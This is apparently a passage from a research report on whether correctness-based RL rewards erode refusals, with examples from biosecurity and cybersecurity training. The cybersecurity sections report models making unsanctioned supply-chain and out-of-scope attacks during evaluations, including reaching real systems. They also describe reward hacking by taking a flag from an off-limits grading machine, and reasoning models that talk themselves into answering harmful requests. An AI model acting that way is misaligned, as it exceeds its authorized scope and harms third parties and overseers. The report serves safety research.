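Using WMDP as a reward in reinforcement learning would discourage refusal even in a model with no dangerous knowledge. The original scoring only compares the probabilities of four letters, so the model cannot refuse, but in reinforcement learning it would write out its answer and could decline. A random guess would then score 0.25 on average, while a refusal would score zero. In a group of two random guesses and two refusals, at least one guess is right 44 percent of the time, and the update then pushes the model away from refusing.

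Reversing the reward would not fix this. If wrong answers earned the point, the model could learn to pick them while keeping the knowledge. Li and colleagues checked their unlearned models for such hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. A reversed reward would not guarantee that result, and it could also teach the model to mislead people with legitimate questions.

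The direct danger of training on either set is probably modest, since the developers removed the most hazardous material and the answers are multiple-choice letters rather than protocols. But the effect might reach beyond the published questions. Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions as a private test, and their two models scored about as well on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. If removing the public knowledge also removes the private knowledge, training on the public questions might also teach the private knowledge, though they did not test this.

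Some of the lost refusals would also not be worth keeping. Working virologists have good reason to ask many VCT questions, and a model that declines nearly all of them is of little use to those virologists.

### What BioReason's reward checks

Biology models already train on correctness rewards. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a recent shift from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, most notably GRPO. One of its examples is BioReason, which joins a DNA sequence model to a language model so the language model can reason about genetic data. *BioReason* reports large gains in predicting which disease pathway a genetic change affects.

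*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how models built in this way are trained. Models that work with RNA data write eight answers to each prompt and earn a reward for identifying the correct target, with additional rewards for following the expected output structure. None of these rewards measures harm. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the weight used for ether0.

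A successor, Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, predicts what proteins do. Its reinforcement learning uses proteins whose functions are known from experiments. The model also writes out its reasoning so that researchers can examine a prediction before deciding whether to test it in the laboratory. This helps catch wrong predictions, but it does not prevent someone from misusing a correct one.

Correct answers about most proteins and disease genes are useful and carry little danger. The risk would rise if a developer applied the same kind of correctness check to questions about changes that make a virus more harmful. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which turns biological literature into training data and runs GRPO on 50,000 questions, shows how broad the questions can become. The number of hazardous correct answers in such a set depends on which papers go into it.

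### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A correct answer can be about a dangerous subject without enabling anyone to do harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score on WMDP, their test, may still be unable to combine facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. The person using the model also has to carry out those steps.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and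 producing the virus.

Four people with access to language models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent of that group), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025. Their safety classifiers were off, so they cannot explain the result.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. At the rates they saw, they estimate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggested that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial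 benefit.

The participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how to handle a flask or recognize healthy cells, which is hard to convey in text.

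The trial does not show that correct answers are harmless to give out. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Some of the failures therefore came from incorrect answers, which a correctness reward would reduce. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, since it supplied the laboratory and the materials.

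### Reports on stronger models in 2026

Newer models have more knowledge, but there is less evidence on what people can do with them. SecureBio had three experienced biologists question GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours before its release, with the filter on its biology output turned off. The model usually gave high-level guidance and withheld practical details. SecureBio judged that this would probably limit the model's value to novices, but that the model could still help experts, for instance by identifying the main obstacles in a research plan.

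Some of the refusals contained the answer. In one set of protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 would decline, offer a safer alternative, and then name tools that were correct for the original request. On one of these tasks it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points. Rewarding refusals would therefore require checking more than the opening sentence.

Reflection AI ran its own trial with 20 people who had no science background. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, and they did no laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85 percent of that group's points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without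 a model and one participant could change the result so much.

Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons, though it notes some uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated High for biological and chemical risk, which is not the top level, according to the technology news site Notebookcheck. None of this repeats Hong and colleagues' trial with 2026 models, so how much more a novice could now achieve in a laboratory remains unknown.

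### Detail, availability and the person asking

Whether a correct answer does harm depends partly on how much of it someone can act on. An explanation of why a virus spreads and a procedure for altering it can both be accurate, but only the procedure tells the reader what to do in the lab. GPT-5.5 seemed to draw the line roughly between the two. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, builds a similar judgment into the reward. The line is imperfect, since GPT-5.5 avoided giving explicit protocols but supplied search terms for finding them.

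The hazard of a correct answer also depends on what the person could have found without the model. Li and colleagues say that parts of WMDP cover knowledge a low-skilled person can readily find online, so a correct answer there adds little. VCT questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web, so a correct answer to one could add more. Hong and colleagues' internet group is useful because, without it, every success by people with language models would have been credited to the models.

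The same answer can also be more useful to an expert than to a novice, who may be unable to spot a mistake, ask a good follow-up question or carry out the work. The user's intentions matter too, but a model can do little to check them. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 offered help "if your goal is legitimate" and then continued as though it was. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users a model without the hazardous knowledge and reserving the full one for people whose identity and purpose the developer has verified.

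A verifier that compares an answer with a key has none of this information. BioTIER supplies some of it by assuming a general user. Of the requests it marks for refusal, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Beam refused 67.3 percent of these and 62.9 percent of the requests related to catastrophic harm. The test counts both kinds of refusal as correct for a member of the public, but a virologist with an approved project might need many of the 149 requests answered.

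## Cybersecurity rewards for captured flags and working exploits

Companies hire security testers to break into their computers and find weak points before criminals do. Both testers and criminals use exploits, which are inputs or programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. Security exercises suit RLVR well because a program can easily check whether an exploit works, but the usual verifiers don't check whether anyone gave permission to use it.

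### Two ways to check an attack

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organizers hide a secret string of text, called the flag, where a participant should be able to reach it only by exploiting a flaw. They keep a copy as the answer key. The model submits a string, and a program scores it 1 if it matches the key exactly and 0 otherwise, without checking how the model got it. A long random flag is almost impossible to guess, so a match is good evidence that the model found it.

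*CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark built from real software flaws, uses a different check. In its main setting, the model receives a program's source code from before the developers fixed a flaw, along with a description of the flaw. It then has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The verifier runs this input on the old version and on the patched one, using sanitizers, which are tools that detect memory errors and stop the program. Only one of the four possible results earns the point:

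| Old version | Patched version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs | 1 |
| Crashes | Crashes | 0 |
| Runs | Runs | 0 |
| Runs | Crashes | 0 |

The patched version serves as a control. A complex program can crash in many ways, so an input that crashes both versions has probably triggered a flaw other than the patched one.

The rule sometimes gives the wrong verdict. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, notes that an incomplete patch makes the rule reject correct inputs, and that unrelated changes between the two versions can reverse the verdict. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an input can pass by exposing a real defect other than the reported one. Even if these errors were corrected, the verdict would not depend on whose software the model was attacking.

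Crashing a program also falls well short of exploiting it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) used both crash comparison and flag capture to score models on 100 tasks from 53 widely used projects. The models received the old and patched programs without source code and had to work out what the patch had fixed. The best model triggered the flaw in 88 percent of tasks but captured a flag by exploiting it in only 20 percent. A developer who rewards captured flags instead of crashes is therefore teaching the model the whole attack rather than an early part of it.

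### Training on generated cryptography challenges

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small model to capture flags. Their program generates puzzles from 50 kinds of weak or badly used encryption. It picks a scheme, randomizes the keys and encrypts a random flag, and a language model adds a short story around the puzzle. They generated 5,000 puzzles for training and another 50, checked by hand, for testing.

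They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, with GRPO for about 250 steps, sampling eight attempts at each puzzle. In each attempt, the model could run Python code up to four times. The team used only easy puzzles for training. On harder ones, the model found the flag so rarely that it settled for the smaller rewards that they had added for good form:

| What the model did | Reward |
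|---|---|
| Submitted the correct flag | 1.0 |
| Ran code without an error | 0.5 |
| Wrote a valid request to run code | 0.2 |
| Put its answer in the right format | 0.1 |

If these rewards are added together, a solved puzzle earns 1.8 and a failed attempt with working code and a properly formatted answer earns 0.8. A refusal in ordinary prose earns nothing. The team also deducted points when the model invented a flag or the output of its code.

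The smaller rewards put more pressure on refusals than a plain correctness reward does. In a group of three refusals and one failed attempt, a plain correctness reward gives no signal, while the smaller rewards give the failed attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal −0.58. This is harmless with toy puzzles, but if a developer applied the same rewards to attacks on real software, the model could start refusing less before it had completed a single attack.

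Training clearly helped on the team's own puzzles, though the size of the gain is less certain. With no hints during training, the model solved 88 percent of the test puzzles at least once in eight tries, and two versions trained with hints reached 90 percent. Muzsai and colleagues give the starting figure as 35 percent in the text, but their tables imply 10 percent. The 10 percent figure covers all 50 test puzzles, while they describe the trained models' scores as coming from the easy ones, so it may not be comparable with those scores.

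The skill carried over only partly to other tests. On picoCTF, a public set of 120 challenges in several areas of security, the two versions trained with hints improved by 11 percentage points, to 18 percent. The version trained without hints improved by one point.

Muzsai and colleagues mainly discuss the safety of their own equipment. Some of the model's code used so much memory that it crashed the environment it ran in, and they recommend isolation, time limits and memory limits. They also warn that a model with network tools could accidentally overload an outside service. They do not discuss someone using the trained model for an attack, and they released the puzzles and the training code. The omission matters little for a small model that learned from easy ciphers. But their tests did count caution as failure in one case, since OpenAI's o3 often ran into content moderation, which left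 tasks unfinished and lowered its score.

Later projects apply similar rewards to more realistic attacks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a model to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account, and its main reward was a yes-or-no check for success. *MiMo-V2.6* describes reinforcement learning on flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software and supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The MiMo-V2.6 report calls for a verifier that is accurate, deterministic and inexpensive to run, and a verifier can meet all three requirements without checking for harm.

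### The exploit that a defender needs

Rewarding working attacks makes sense because defenders need them too. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which a model must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and then repair the code. A program's maintainer can use that input to confirm that the flaw is real and check that the repair works, but an attacker can use it as the starting point for a break-in.

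In chemistry and biology, an answer's content often gives some indication of the danger. But with an exploit, the attacker and the person who has to fix the flaw both want the complete, working version, and removing details would make it less useful to both.

*CyberBinGym* explains that comparing a program before and after a patch can reveal how to attack computers that have not yet installed it. The same exploit can do little damage once everyone has installed the patch, so its danger changes with time.

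A safety score that judges only the output, such as the one in safe-completion training, would work poorly here. OpenAI distinguishes two risks of its most capable security models: malicious people may use them, or the models may take unauthorized actions themselves. A developer can reduce the first risk by checking who the user is. *CyberBinGym*, for example, ran its main experiments with safeguards off under trusted-access programs, which give approved users fuller capabilities. The second risk depends on the model's actions during the task, which a developer can record.

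### The same flag from two machines

Suppose an exercise allows a model to attack machine A, where the flag is hidden. Machine B holds the grading files, including a copy of the flag, and is off limits. The model makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Flag check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into A and submits the flag | 1 | +1 |
| Breaks into B and submits the same flag | 1 | +1 |
| Cannot break into A, stops and says so | 0 | −1 |
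| Submits a wrong string | 0 | −1 |

The first two attempts end with the same string, so the verifier gives them the same reward and the update reinforces both equally. The result is worse if A is too hard for the model, because an attempt that breaks into B may then be the only success in the group. That attempt would get an advantage of +1.73, while the attempt that stops and admits failure would get −0.58.

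The attack on B can fairly be called ordinary reward hacking, since the exercise was meant to test whether the model could break into A. But the problem can also arise without a stray copy of the answer. Under the crash rule, an input scores 1 whether the model developed it on its own copy of the program or by testing it on a stranger's server.

A scope check could catch some of this. A program could compare the machines the model contacted with a list of permitted ones, then multiply the flag score by 1 if all of them were permitted and by 0 otherwise. The attack on B would then score 0, but so would stopping, so the reward still would not favor the honest attempt. If B were the only machine the model broke into, every attempt would score 0 and the group would give no signal.

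Subtracting a point for leaving the permitted area works better. In that last group, the attack on B scores −1 and the other three attempts score 0, so the attack on B gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The model can then learn to stay within bounds even when the exercise is impossible. This penalty requires a record of the model's actions, which *CyberBinGym* already reviews to reject reward hacking. Someone must also write down what is permitted, and a list of machines can miss harm done through a service the model is allowed to use.

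### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested for this kind of behavior before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It published the results on September 28, 2026, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, which can harm everyone who installs it. AISI gave the model a difficult security exercise with what looked like an open internet connection, and nobody asked it to attack anything outside the exercise.

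Astra completed an out-of-scope attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. The attacks affected no real systems because other language models simulated the results of every action.

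The instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published before AISI's post, reports the behavior in 60 of 499 runs (about 12 percent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 percent rate is well below the later 29.2 percent, so AISI may have changed the test or how it counted attacks.

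Astra usually considered whether it had permission. It tried to ask the user in 81 percent of cases, whereas the two older models never asked. The automated reply was to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such a reply is arguably a kind of permission, but it did not extend the exercise to other people's software.

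The main weakness of the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If the model attacks only when it believes its environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the open internet. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The finding does not show that correctness rewards caused the attacks. AISI compared finished models, which differ in many ways, and did not train versions of Astra with and without such rewards. OpenAI says its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, so the rewards did not depend on correctness alone. A model that had learned to value a captured flag over the limits of an exercise might carry out such attacks, but so might one that misread vague instructions or believed the targets were fake.

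Anthropic looked for a cause in its training after Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security evaluations. It was particularly concerned about biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. It found some biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but this did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly encourage the behavior. It did not find a single root cause.

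### Changes to training and testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached real systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and evaluation, and it now requires models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before staff can use them. OpenAI describes the penalty for unauthorized actions only in general terms and does not present the penalty as a response to the incident.

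OpenAI also built a test much like the example of machines A and B. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and planted a second flag in the surrounding system, outside the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it captured the proper flag in 1.3 percent of runs.

| Out-of-scope behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
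|---|---|---|
| Attacked OpenAI's planted flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed AISI's simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of the planted-flag test, so the zero suggests that what Astra learned from other tasks carried over to this one. AISI's result shows that it did not carry over to every kind of trespass. A model could learn to leave the grading system alone without learning to leave other people's software alone. OpenAI warns that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world.

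Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misaligned behavior and is expanding its alignment training. It found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It has also added a security exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, so the right course is to stop. In a simulated repeat of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

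AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute responded by adding live monitoring and new limits on internet access, meant to block malicious agents. These measures contain a model during a test but do not change what it learned in training.

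A simpler fix is to tell the model which systems are in scope, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents did. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But stronger hints that it was on the real internet did little to change Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

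## Does training on maths and code weaken refusals?

A reward that doesn't account for harm can favour a dangerous answer only if a training question has one. Questions in school mathematics and ordinary programming rarely do, so a model could practise them at length and still refuse to help someone make a poison. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that refusals survive this kind of training. It gives a mathematical argument and compares Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR.

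Earlier researchers had found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can make the model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless. Cho and colleagues wanted to know whether RLVR has the same side effect.

### The covariance result

Cho and colleagues treat answering a question as two steps. The model first picks a path, roughly a pattern of reasoning, and then writes the words. For a given question, each path r has a probability g(r) of leading to a correct answer and s(r) of leading to a safe one. They assume that training changes how often the model picks each path but not g(r) or s(r).

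The model that best balances correctness against the drift penalty, weighted by β, picks each path with probability:

p*(r) = p₀(r) · w(r) / Z, where w(r) = exp( g(r) / β )

Here p₀(r) is the path's probability before training, and Z is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The weight w is 1 for a path that never leads to a correct answer and exp(1/β) for one that always does. The smaller β is, the more training favours the correct paths.

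The trained model's safety is the average of s under these new probabilities, which works out as E[s · w] / E[w], with both averages taken over the starting model's paths. Subtracting the original safety, E[s], leaves:

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The covariance, Cov(s, w), is positive if safer paths tend to be more correct and negative if they tend to be less correct. Cho and colleagues present the size of this ratio as an upper limit on the change, but their proof shows that it is the exact change.

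If safety and correctness are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and training doesn't change the share of safe answers. Suppose that 90 percent of a model's correct answers are safe and so are 90 percent of its incorrect ones. However much probability training moves from incorrect answers to correct ones, 90 percent of the answers will still be safe. The covariance is also practically zero for mathematics, because practically every answer to a problem about fractions is safe and s is therefore almost the same for every path.

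However, the result does not directly cover safety tests, because the training objective averages only over the training questions and safety tests use other prompts. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward would be zero outside its target tasks, which would give every path the same weight there. But a language model uses the same network for all prompts, so training on algebra could change how it answers a request for help with a crime. The formula cannot rule this out, so the claim that maths training does not affect refusals depends on the experiments.

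### Eight models before and after training

Cho and colleagues tested six models trained with RLVR, five on mathematics and one on code. They trained some of these models themselves and used other developers' releases for the rest. They also tested two publicly available models that had learned mathematical reasoning through supervised fine-tuning.

Each model answered 1,418 prompts from five sets. The largest set has 1,000 harmful requests of many kinds, and the others cover hate speech, controversial subjects, physical safety and harmful questions. One judge model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified it as harmful or harmless.

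On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR (95 percent range 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. The 0-to-4 score barely changed after RLVR (−0.019) but rose by 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning.

The results for individual models are less uniform. Weighting each set by its number of prompts gives these shares of harmful answers:

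| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
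| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

All of the average improvement comes from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist maths model. It already gave harmful answers to three prompts in five, so it had few refusals to lose. The other four models became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average.

The largest of these increases was in the 32-billion-parameter model, which was the safest at the start. On the set of 1,000 prompts, its share of harmful answers went from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, a difference of nearly four standard errors. Cho and colleagues pool all six runs to test whether harmfulness rose overall, so the two large decreases hide the smaller increases. "Little change" fairly describes most of these runs, but "no loss of safety" is too strong for the 32-billion-parameter one.

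The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven, because OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from other datasets and changed far more. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 13.3 percent before training, 16.7 percent after RLVR, and 60.0 and 53.3 percent after the two kinds of supervised training. The RLVR model may have stayed safer partly because it had learned less. But Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.6 to 78.2 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems after RLVR, while its share of harmful answers rose by less than three points, so a model can evidently learn a good deal of mathematics this way without becoming much less safe.

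An independent study found a similar result. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for a 405-billion-parameter model at each stage of training. The model averaged 85.5 on six safety tests just before RLVR and 86.7 just after, while its mathematics score rose from 59.9 to 67.3. RLVR was the only training stage between the two versions. However, this is a single model, and its developers had included safety among the skills they wanted it to have.

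None of this training used hazardous questions. The tests used general harmful prompts, such as ones about hate speech or injury, rather than the expert questions in chemistry, biology or computer security whose correct answers would most help an attacker. A model might keep refusing crude requests but still answer a technical question whose danger is less obvious.

### The same formula on a hazardous question

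The covariance formula also applies when the training question is itself dangerous. Suppose the starting model refuses such a question 90 percent of the time and gives a correct, unsafe answer the other 10 percent. Only the unsafe answer earns the point. Safety and correctness are then perfectly negatively correlated, because each response has exactly one of the two.

With β at 0.5, the unsafe answer has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and the refusal has a weight of 1. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.739 and 0.9, which add up to 1.639. The unsafe answer's new probability is 0.739 / 1.639, or 0.45. With β at 0.1 the weight is exp(10), or about 22,000, and refusal all but disappears:

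| Answer | Before | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.0004 |
| Correct and unsafe | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.9996 |

At β = 0.5, the covariance is −0.575. Dividing it by the mean weight of 1.639 gives a change in safety of −0.35, which matches the drop from 0.90 to 0.55.

Cho and colleagues anticipate that independence will sometimes fail, and they offer a second guarantee for that case. They prove that the change in safety can never exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's path probabilities have moved from the original ones:

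|change in safety| ≤ √χ²( π* ‖ π₀ )

In the example with β at 0.5, the right-hand side is about 1.17. Safety is a probability, so it cannot change by more than 1, and the guarantee rules nothing out. The problem gets worse with a lighter penalty. As β approaches zero, the bound in an example like this approaches √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of a correct answer before training. This value is below 1 only if the model was already answering the question correctly more than half the time, in which case it had few refusals left to protect.

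### How small β is in practice

The values of 0.5 and 0.1 make the arithmetic easy to follow, but they are far higher, and therefore more cautious, than those developers use. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) used 0.01 on school mathematics.

Lower values of β sometimes work better for the trained task. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared 0.001 with 0.04, which it gives as GRPO's original default. The smaller value produced slightly higher scores on three of four tasks, and the larger one led to a period of long, often nonsensical responses during training. Researchers commonly set β to zero, even in training meant to make a model safer, as in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning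 Models via Verification* (2026).

For a question with one correct answer and one refusal, the formula multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(1/β):

| β | Used in | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Original GRPO default | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | School mathematics run | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.005 | ether0 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| 0.001 | Cho and colleagues, 32B model | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.0001 | Cho and colleagues, 7B models | 9 × 10⁴³⁴² |

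Even at 0.04, an unsafe answer that the model originally gave once in a million attempts would end up with a probability above 99.99 percent.

Real training runs don't reach the best possible model under the objective, which is what the formula describes. They stop after some number of steps, and an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts will probably never come up. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so the figures show only roughly how strong the pull is. Still, they make it unlikely that the drift penalty kept the models safe in Cho and colleagues' experiments. The harmless training questions are a better explanation, perhaps together with the decision to stop training early.

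*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that RLVR on its own puts no limit on how far a model's language can drift from ordinary text, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. This is another reason not to count on RLVR keeping a model close to its starting point. The proof concerns the legibility of a model's reasoning, not its refusals, so it doesn't contradict the safety measurements.

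### Models that became more compliant

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found large losses of safety after training on harmless subjects. They tested nine reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on 313 harmful prompts. The rate of harmful answers rose from less than 5 percent before training on mathematics, code or similar material to between 60 and 95 percent afterwards.

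The reasoning models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the prompts, they labelled 95 to 99 percent as unsafe. But in their written reasoning they often justified answering, for instance by assuming that someone who asked how to steal credit card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in roughly 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers.

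Most of these models were trained at least partly with supervised fine-tuning, so their results agree with what Cho and colleagues found for that method. Yong and Bach list two as trained with reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, according to a footnote, and that earlier stage could explain its behaviour. The other, UniReason, is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems, and is the most direct counterexample to Cho and colleagues' result.

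The two studies count harm differently. Yong and Bach count an answer as harmful if it contains a single non-trivial detail, while the yes-or-no judge used by Cho and colleagues doesn't count vague or very short answers. This difference may explain part of the disagreement but probably not most of it, since the starting models scored below 5 percent even on Yong and Bach's stricter measure.

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B, one of the supervised models, after adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to its 1,000 ordinary training examples. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2 to 4.9 percent, with no loss of reasoning ability. They did not try this with RLVR.

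Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, audited a wider range of behaviour. They compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models and averaged the results by type of training:

| Measure | Ordinary model | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 31.4% | 41.9% |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 13.5% | 20.9% | 40.9% |
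| Refused harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 15.8% | 82.7% |
| Declined questions about events after its training data | 24.5% | 16.7% | 77.4% |

On these measures GRPO did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, which fits Cho and colleagues' ranking, but it still changed behaviour. The GRPO models refused more of the harmless ethics questions and declined fewer of the questions whose answers they could not have known. A simple shift towards answering everything would not explain the extra refusals.

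In their audit, Kini and colleagues report that safety on harmful requests fell from 80 to 20 percent, but this was in distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model, not in models trained with GRPO. They also used models that other developers had trained and released, so GRPO may not be the only difference between a model and its baseline. They describe their analysis of drift as diagnostic rather than causal.

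Tu and colleagues, whose counts of unanswered questions showed that reasoning models readily attempt questions they might have left alone, take a middle position. They argue that RLVR carries a "tax" of overconfidence, weaker instruction-following and greater exposure to attack, partly because long written reasoning gives attackers more to exploit. But they call this tax "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR", since supervised training on reasoning has similar effects.

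### The mix of training questions

The disagreement over maths and code has limited bearing on harm-blindness. If every correct answer in the training set is harmless, a reward that deducts points for harm gives the same scores as one that ignores it. A harm penalty on UniReason's maths problems would therefore have had nothing to penalize, and would not have prevented the model's refusals from weakening. The remedy in that case is to add safety examples, as Yong and Bach did.

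When training includes hazardous questions, the two rewards differ, and training can push the model to stop refusing. Researchers have found that rewards aimed at harmful prompts can weaken refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that supervised training can also weaken them, even without harmful examples, if it teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows how much the training mix can matter, though for rule-breaking rather than refusals. Shen trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on simulated office and computing tasks. In some tasks, the model could finish the job within its instructions but would earn more reward by breaking them, for example by making more calls to an outside service than allowed. The reward measured the work correctly, since the extra calls did get more done.

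When such conflicts made up a quarter of the training tasks, the model broke the limit to gain reward in 97.9 percent of its attempts at them after 128 updates. The same behaviour was good work when the model had permission for the extra calls. Shen then subtracted one point whenever the model broke a rule. In principle, this works if the deduction is larger than the most a model could gain by cheating. On 32 new tasks with changing requirements, both models did all the work, but the one trained with the deduction did so without a violation 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for the one trained on the task reward alone.

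Shen's tasks always had a permitted solution, so the model could earn a reward without breaking a rule. When a question's only correct answer is dangerous, the model must give that answer to earn the reward, so the incentive to answer rather than refuse should be at least as strong as the incentive to break rules in Shen's tasks.

A small share of hazardous training questions could also do damage that an overall average would miss. If 1 percent of the training questions resembled the worked example with β at 0.5, safety on those questions would fall by 35 percentage points, but average safety across all the training questions would fall by only about a third of a point. ether0's training problems, which included routes to arbitrary target molecules and questions about toxicity, could have contained such a minority, whereas the problems Cho and colleagues used almost certainly did not. Whether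 a harm-blind reward matters therefore depends on what is in the training set. To find out, a developer would have to measure refusals on hazardous questions from the same field before and after training, which none of these studies did.

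## DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaAlign, which choose the reward by the type of prompt

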